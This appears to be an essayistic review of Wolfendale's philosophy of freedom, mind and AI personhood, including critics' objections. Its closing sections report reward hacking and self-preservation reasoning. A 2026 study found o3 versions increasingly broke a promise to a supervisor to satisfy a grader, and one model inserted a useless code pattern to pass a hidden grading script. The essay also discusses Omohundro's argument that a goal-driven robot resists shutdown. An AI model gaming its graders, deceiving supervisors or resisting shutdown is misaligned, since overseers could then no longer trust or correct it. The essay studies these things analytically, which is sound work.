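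Her complaint about renaming is more serious, because it raises the question of what "more freedom" means. Wolfendale argues that liberals mistake freedom for the absence of interference, and that economists and theorists of rational choice assume that choosing takes no effort. Choosing takes attention, and people have only so much of it. More options can therefore leave a person less free, since someone who spends every evening comparing energy tariffs and insurance policies may never get round to asking how she wants to live.

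In an essay on games, Wolfendale defines them as artworks whose medium is freedom. We don't decide what our options are in ordinary life, but the designer of a board game decides what options the players have. A good designer gives them a few choices that matter rather than many trivial ones.

The point about attention is sound, though Wolfendale's targets are less uniform than he implies. Mill cared a great deal about education, and the economist Herbert Simon wrote about the limits of attention decades ago. The point also brings back Newson's objection, because Wolfendale needs some idea of what is important to say that choosing a tariff is trivial and choosing a way of life is important. He could say that important choices are those that affect our ability to make and revise other choices. This would explain why schooling matters more than tariffs, but perhaps not why friendship does.

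### Newson on animals, justice and politics

Newson's other objections concern who counts as free and what follows politically. Wolfendale distinguishes sharply between rational beings and other animals, and is sure enough of the distinction to argue against vegetarianism. Newson sees no good reason for it. Wolfendale favours theories in which the brain constantly predicts its surroundings and corrects its errors, but several supporters of these theories think all living things do something similar. A slime mould moving towards sugar would then have a minimal sense that the sugar is good. Newson suggests that evolution has produced many kinds of reasoner, with different degrees of autonomy.

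A reply can be drawn from *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens*. Wolfendale grants that animals differ enormously, that bees communicate and that crows make tools. He draws his line according to whether there is any limit to what a creature's signals can be about. A bee can dance the direction and distance of a patch of flowers, but it can't add that the flowers may have closed by now, or ask how another bee knows. This difference is real and may be one of kind, but it concerns what creatures can think, and a pig can suffer without being able to ask why. If only freedom matters necessarily, it is hard to see how the pig's pain matters at all, except to us.

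Newson also asks where Wolfendale gets his idea of justice. He quotes the *Xenofeminist Manifesto* with approval: "If nature is unjust, change nature." Newson asks how we know what is unjust if nature gives us no guidance. Wolfendale supports access to hormones and surgery for people who want to change their sexual characteristics. Newson thinks the obvious reason to support this is that it relieves distress and makes people more equal, not that we are free to do it, since people are also free to use Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to make pornographic images of real people.

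Wolfendale has a better answer to this than Newson allows. He tells us to care about the freedom of others as well as our own. Hormones give people more control over their lives, while the images take control away from the people in them, so his principle correctly distinguishes the two cases. He also doesn't have to ignore facts about human bodies, because he can treat distress as a reason to act without assuming that what distresses us will never change. Newson offers accelerationists a similar view, that we have a nature but it keeps evolving, and Wolfendale could accept it without changing much of his own.

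On politics, she finds the opening essays "heavy on galvanising rhetoric but light on economic or tactical detail". She also doubts that the theory favours the left. Wolfendale says that our ability to understand and change ourselves depends partly on our ability to do so collectively. A right-accelerationist could reply that dependence on others is one more natural obstacle to overcome. Wolfendale's remarks about attention help a little, since free time and good schools cost money that many people don't have, but they only show that somebody has to pay for freedom. A libertarian who thinks markets would provide it more cheaply disagrees with Wolfendale about economics, and the theory of freedom can't settle that disagreement.

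### Nietzschean objections

Alexander, who wrote his doctoral thesis on Nietzsche, objects to the whole programme. He admits he hadn't read either of Wolfendale's books, and a commenter on his blog told him he should have read them before dismissing them. He distrusts anyone who builds a system, quoting Nietzsche's remark that the will to a system shows a lack of integrity. He says he doesn't care whether he contradicts himself. He also suspects that "just another fevered dream of a future utopia" underlies the theory.

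The charge of utopianism doesn't fit Wolfendale well, because a utopia is a finished state and he thinks that any institution may need revising, including the ones his own side would like to set up. Alexander may not mind holding inconsistent opinions, but inconsistent desires are harder to ignore. Someone who wants to finish a book and never work in the evenings will find that she can't have both, regardless of what she thinks of systems.

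Alexander's main objection concerns humans' animal origins. The publisher's description of Wolfendale's book refers to freeing reason from "every petty naturalism", whereas Nietzsche wanted to put human beings back into nature and show that even virtue has animal origins. Wolfendale agrees about the origins. *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens* draws on Nietzsche's and Foucault's accounts of how societies turned human bodies into responsible agents, and it requires that every step from drives to reasoning could have happened naturally. But he denies that the origin of reason determines what it can do now. For example, people probably first counted things like sheep or days, but this doesn't limit number theory.

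Gamez (2025) makes a more scholarly objection of the same kind to Brassier. Drawing on Nietzsche and Foucault, *Being Truly Wrong* argues that nihilism comes from a religious habit of submitting to truth, as if facts themselves could bind us, and that Brassier never gave up this habit. Wolfendale says that in describing the world we give it complete authority over whether we are right, which might seem to expose him to the same objection, but he thinks we give it that authority ourselves, by how we treat one another's claims. A Nietzschean could refuse to give the world this authority, but would then have trouble saying that virtue really does have animal origins, or that Wolfendale is wrong about human beings.

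## How did he come to write about AI, and what does he argue?

Wolfendale came to AI through the theory of norms in his thesis. Brandom holds that understanding a claim means drawing inferences and taking responsibility for them. That doesn't obviously require a biological body, so anyone who agrees with Brandom has to ask whether a machine could understand claims too and, if not, what it lacks.

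### Computational Kantianism

This question became Wolfendale's research project at the University of Johannesburg. The university says his "computational Kantianism" involves both reading Kant through AI research and using Kant to understand what people are trying to build when they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system competent across the whole range of intellectual tasks.

Kant is useful here because he asked what any mind must be able to do to experience a single world, not how the human brain does it. He thought a mind needs sensibility, which takes in particular things, and understanding, which brings them under general concepts. In *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction*, an interview with Anthony Morgan for The Philosopher, Wolfendale (2021) finds a similar division in the history of AI. Early programs reasoned from explicit statements. They could in principle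 combine any two facts, but they ran into the frame problem. Deep neural networks learn from examples which features matter for a task, such as telling cats from dogs. In 2021, though, engineers often had to retrain a network from scratch before it could use a new kind of information. Wolfendale thinks a general intelligence has to combine the two strengths so that it can bring anything relevant into one picture of the world. Following Kant, he calls this capacity judgement.

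Language models have since weakened one side of that contrast. A cook can tell a model that her kitchen is 3,000 metres up and ask about boiling eggs, without anyone having to retrain it. Wolfendale takes some account of this in his 2026 essay for Aeon, where he says that models which reason in intermediate steps are significantly better at imitating human intelligence because "language is the medium of metacognition" (thinking about one's own thinking).

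### Mind, brain and body

In his Rorotoko piece, Wolfendale calls himself "a computationalist at heart" but rejects the idea that the mind is software and the brain is hardware. He thinks people took this metaphor from the devices on their desks, when they should have looked at the mathematical theory of computation.

We can copy software from one laptop to another and leave both laptops otherwise unchanged, but most of the machines in Turing's theory run no software in this sense. Each follows a fixed table of rules, and only a "universal" machine also reads a second table from its tape and carries that out. So a brain could compute without containing a program that anyone could extract. When someone learns to ride a bicycle, the connections between her neurons change, and it's hard to say which part of the result is program and which is machine.

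Many philosophers who stress the importance of the body dislike the metaphor too. They think philosophers since Plato have been wrong to treat mathematical proof as the model of thinking. In their view, most of what we do is more like making tea in an unfamiliar kitchen, where we fit our fingers to the cup without reasoning from premises, and abstract thought grows out of skills like this. Some of them conclude that only a creature with a living body could think.

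Wolfendale accepts much of this but not the conclusion. He thinks the argument rests on confusing what enables a capacity with what limits it, and facts about human minds with facts about every possible mind. For example, we locate sounds using a rule of thumb that depends on the distance between our ears. It doesn't follow that we can only think about what we can hear, or that every thinker needs ears.

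His favourite counterexample is Smale's theorem, which implies that a sphere can be turned inside out without creasing, provided its surface may pass through itself. No physical ball can do this, and when Stephen Smale proved the theorem, nobody could picture how to do it. Several mathematicians eventually worked out a method together, and one of them, Bernard Morin, was blind. Wolfendale sees no reason why humans, aliens and AIs couldn't collaborate in the same way.

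A defender of embodiment could answer that Morin had hands, and that all these mathematicians first learned about space by moving around in it.

Wolfendale addresses this more directly in another argument. He separates three jobs that a human body does: incarnation (something physical has to do the thinking), interaction (it has to affect its surroundings and respond to them) and immersion (it needs an immediate practical grip on those surroundings). One body ordinarily does all three, but they can be separated. A pool player feels the ball at the tip of the cue rather than in her hands. A surgeon who operates by remote control has her brain on one continent and her practical grip on another. Wolfendale concludes that a virtual body could do the job of a living one.

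This is persuasive up to a point, but the pool player and the surgeon both learned to act in ordinary bodies before extending that skill. Neither case shows whether something that never had a living body could acquire immersion.

### 1000 + 10

Wolfendale's thread "Varieties of Rule Following" has the narrower aim of showing that a machine and a mathematician can mean the same thing by "plus".

His target is Kripke's puzzle about what makes it true that someone means addition and not a rival function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* describes a version in which the rival gives 5 once the numbers reach 57. Wolfendale's rival returns 0 for anything past 1005. Suppose a pupil has only done sums with totals up to 1005. All her answers so far fit both functions, but 1000 + 10 is 1010 if she means addition and 0 if she means the rival.

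The kind of formal specification that Wolfendale appeals to can be as short as two lines:

- n + 0 = n
- n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1

The first line gives 1000 + 0 = 1000. The second then gives 1000 + 1 = 1001, and so on up to 1000 + 10 = 1010. The rival function agrees as far as 1000 + 5 = 1005. At 1000 + 6 it gives 0, but the second line requires 1006, so a programmer who checks the rival against the specification will find that it fails.

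The programmer also has to worry that a machine with the right program will still go wrong. Some ordinary processors behave rather like the rival function. A processor that stores whole numbers in 32 bits, for example, returns 0 when it adds 1 to 4,294,967,295. Programmers call this overflow, test for it, and set aside more memory when they need bigger numbers. Wolfendale explicitly states the conditions of his guarantee: if the circuits work and we keep adding memory, the program will go on adding well past the point where any human would have to stop.

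"Doll" is different because nobody has a specification for it. Nothing settles whether a scarecrow or a talking robot with a face is a doll, and a committee that drew up rules for such cases would be changing the word's meaning rather than discovering it. Wolfendale says something similar about "customer" and even "quasar", while "list" and "vector", as programmers use them, are like "plus".

A sceptic can still ask what the programmer meant by the two lines, but that doubt applies to people as much as to machines. If nothing makes it true that a processor adds, then nothing makes it true that a mathematician does. To treat them differently, an opponent has to argue that people mean things in their own right, while what a machine does has only the meaning people give it.

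### Are language models' words meaningless?

John Searle argued for that difference in 1980 with his Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook that tells him which characters to send out in reply to the ones that come in. He seems fluent to people outside but understands none of it, and Searle thought the same was true of any computer. Wolfendale uses the term "post-Searlean" for Emily Bender and others who say that language models produce meaningless text. His specification of "plus" doesn't help to answer them, because language models mostly process words like "doll".

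Bender and Alexander Koller argued in a 2020 paper that nobody can learn what a language means from its form alone. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, the paper grew out of a long argument on Twitter two years earlier. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages by undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and starts answering in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when a bear attacks the other person, who asks for help, the octopus can't give a useful answer because it has never connected the word "bear" with bears.

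Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that words have literal meaning only if there are certain kinds of intention behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. Their argument has some merit. If waves happened to leave marks on a beach in the shape of "the tide is coming in", we could read them, but nobody would have told us anything.

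Wolfendale answers in the post "On Post-Searlean Critiques of LLMs", which Belshaw quotes and summarises in *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*. Wolfendale begins with how our words connect to the world. Most of us have never seen a black hole or a case of bowel cancer, but we can talk about both because we rely on experts who have studied them. A model trained on what all these people wrote might also pick up some of that connection.

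Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider and reject a reply of this kind. Someone who knows little about bowel cancer can still intend to use the term as doctors do, but a model can't intend this if it has no intentions.

Here Wolfendale compares what models produce to rumours. He accepts that models have no communicative goals of their own, but a rumour can also take shape without anyone having planned its content, and we still understand it, question it and try to trace its source. The comparison isn't perfect, since each person who passes on a rumour means something by it, while a model can produce a sentence that nobody has asserted. But it separates the question of whether a sentence means something from the question of whether whoever produced it meant something by it, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye tie together. Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a passenger that she can have a refund. She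 knows what follows from that and can hold the airline to it, even if the chatbot hasn't promised anything. For an inferentialist, this is most of what it takes for the sentence to have a meaning. Wolfendale's remark that such systems are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it" fits the chatbot, which has no commitments of its own.

Other critics of Bender and Koller give the models more credit. In a reply summarised in anotherpanacea's *Denotation Without Answerability*, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a model can learn how ideas such as "safe" and "dangerous" relate to each other, and that this is already part of meaning. This is close to Brandom's view. In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, segyges points out that developers now also train models on whether their code runs and their proofs check. The octopus had only messages to learn from, whereas these models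 also learn from whether their output works. Bender and Koller themselves allow that some such signals provide partial "grounding".

### Artificial souls

A system that was strictly playing the game would be a person. In the Aeon essay, Wolfendale asks what it would take to build one. He thinks that in most debates about whether machines could be like us, people confuse intelligence, consciousness and personhood. Researchers now usually define intelligence as the ability to solve problems. "Consciousness" can refer to anything from tasting cocoa to grasping a concept. Treating something as a person means respecting its choices and holding it responsible for them. For each, he looks for a capacity that engineers might try to recreate, and arrives at wisdom, creativity and autonomy.

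For Wolfendale, wisdom is the ability to put intelligence to use, especially by noticing that we have posed a problem badly. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, could beat any human at chess, but it would never try to win by bribing a judge. Wolfendale contrasts wisdom with Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of learning that Eliezer Yudkowsky and some AI researchers admire. Given a string of noughts and ones, an ideal learner considers every program that could have printed it and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. After 010101, a short program that prints "01" forever counts for much more than a long one that prints "010101" and then something else.

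No computer could run this procedure, as its admirers agree. Wolfendale's deeper objection is that each hypothesis is a whole program for predicting everything, so the learner never has separate concepts, such as water or planet, that it could revise one at a time. This seems too strong, because a short program that predicted a telescope's readings might do so by calculating orbits, and part of it would then work much like a concept of a planet. He is right, though, that nothing in the method identifies that part or lets the learner reuse it elsewhere.

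Creativity, the second capacity, is the ability to invent rules as well as follow them. It is much harder to find a proof than to check one, and harder to write a great novel than to recognise one. When we can't search every possibility, we rely on shortcuts, and Wolfendale suggests that style begins in the differences between people's shortcuts. He connects creativity with consciousness because we can intervene in our own imagination, for example by deliberately making an unusual choice. This account leaves out much of what people mean by consciousness and can't show whether a machine could be in pain.

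Autonomy is the capacity to question one's own motives, which is how Wolfendale explains freedom in *The Revenge of Reason*. He thinks machines could have the other two capacities without autonomy, but that we should want them to have it too. He argues that if we hand over our choices to systems that care about nothing, we'll lose the communities in which people challenge one another's taste and judgement. He would rather build machines we can treat as equals, which he calls "Children by any other name."

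The worry about handing over our choices is reasonable, but we could also respond to it by handing over fewer of them. A film club that wants better arguments about films can invite more people. Creating persons to solve a problem of ours is also somewhat awkward for a Kantian, since Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means. Parents sometimes have children for selfish reasons and later love them for their own sake, so the difficulty may not be decisive. Wolfendale doesn't discuss this difficulty in the essay.

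### "Turing and Hegel"

An earlier thread, "Turing and Hegel", discusses in more detail how a machine could come to have a self. In Turing's test, a machine has to converse so well that we can't tell it from a human. Wolfendale imagines an agent that could do this better than the best call-centre worker, following the customer wherever the conversation went. It might still have no wants of its own, only the priorities of the company systems it spoke for. Two such agents could even recognise each other in a limited sense, each predicting the other well enough to keep talking. Wolfendale would call them generally competent, but not persons.

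Wolfendale thinks persons can predict each other only up to a point, because their beliefs and desires keep changing. A person's idea of who she wants to be holds her together through these changes. Following Hegel, he thinks we form this idea by dealing with others who are forming their own. In Hegel's story, two selves meet and fight to the death, because each cares more about asserting itself than about staying alive. One gives in and becomes the other's slave. But the master now depends on recognition from someone he doesn't regard as an equal, so the arrangement is unstable, and only mutual recognition works in the end.

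Wolfendale thinks the AI safety debate is stuck on conflict. Its participants imagine that an alien mind will appear by accident with its own agenda, and that we will have to destroy it, enslave it or submit to it. He replies that selves don't appear spontaneously, and that somebody would have to form an AGI's self through design and upbringing, with even more care than we take over children. Most safety researchers want to make sure that a powerful system shares our aims before anyone trusts it, whereas Wolfendale expects shared aims to follow from mutual recognition.

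In the Aeon essay he adds that safety researchers are wrong to model every agent as maximising some measure of utility, because our preferences are incomplete and keep changing, and most of what we do doesn't maximise anything. He thinks power-seeking looks inevitable only under this model.

### Drives without a self

One well-known argument for worrying about AI doesn't assume that it has an alien self. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the example of a chess robot. If its goal is to play good chess, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't play while it is off. If the robot expects to win another 1,000 games if it stays on, lowering the chance of a shutdown by one percentage point gains it ten wins on average. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a longer piece on Omohundro's site, describes such drives as tendencies that a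 system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them.

Wolfendale knows this work and mentions Omohundro's drives in the thread. His criticism of utility maximisation counts against the calculation, which assumes a robot that cares only about wins, but the basic argument doesn't need that assumption. A robot that merely plans ahead, and can see that being switched off would spoil its plan, already has some reason to prevent it, even if it doesn't value itself or wonder who it wants to be. Omohundro's qualification means designers could try to build in whatever would contradict the drive, but that is a problem about goals, which mutual recognition doesn't solve.

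*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about which motives training produces. The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. These versions had no safety training. The researchers were not addressing Wolfendale, but their results bear on his claim that selves need careful crafting.

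A model whose goal is to please its grader normally behaves like one whose goal is to do what its developers intend, because the grader usually rewards what they intend. To tell the two apart, the researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

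| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In separate coding tests, the researchers had different authorities disagree about style, such as which kind of quotation marks to use. On average, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. When neither authority was the grader, the models' preferences changed much less, so they do not seem to have become more obedient in general.

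Højmark and colleagues also give examples, which they chose because they were striking. In one, a model found a hidden grading script that checked for a certain pattern of code, and added that pattern to a program where it had no use. This is close to bribing the judge, Wolfendale's example of something a chess program would never think of. It requires some of the ingenuity he calls wisdom, but no one has shown that it requires autonomy.

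These results partly support Wolfendale's view, since the models picked up their motives from the way people trained them, and nothing alien appeared from nowhere. But nobody meant to teach them to please the grader, so a motive can arise by accident even in a system with no self. This is a bigger problem for his proposal that we raise machines as we raise children. Upbringing also works partly through approval and correction, and some children learn to behave well only when someone is watching. A machine might similarly learn to show signs of mutual recognition because its teachers approve of them.
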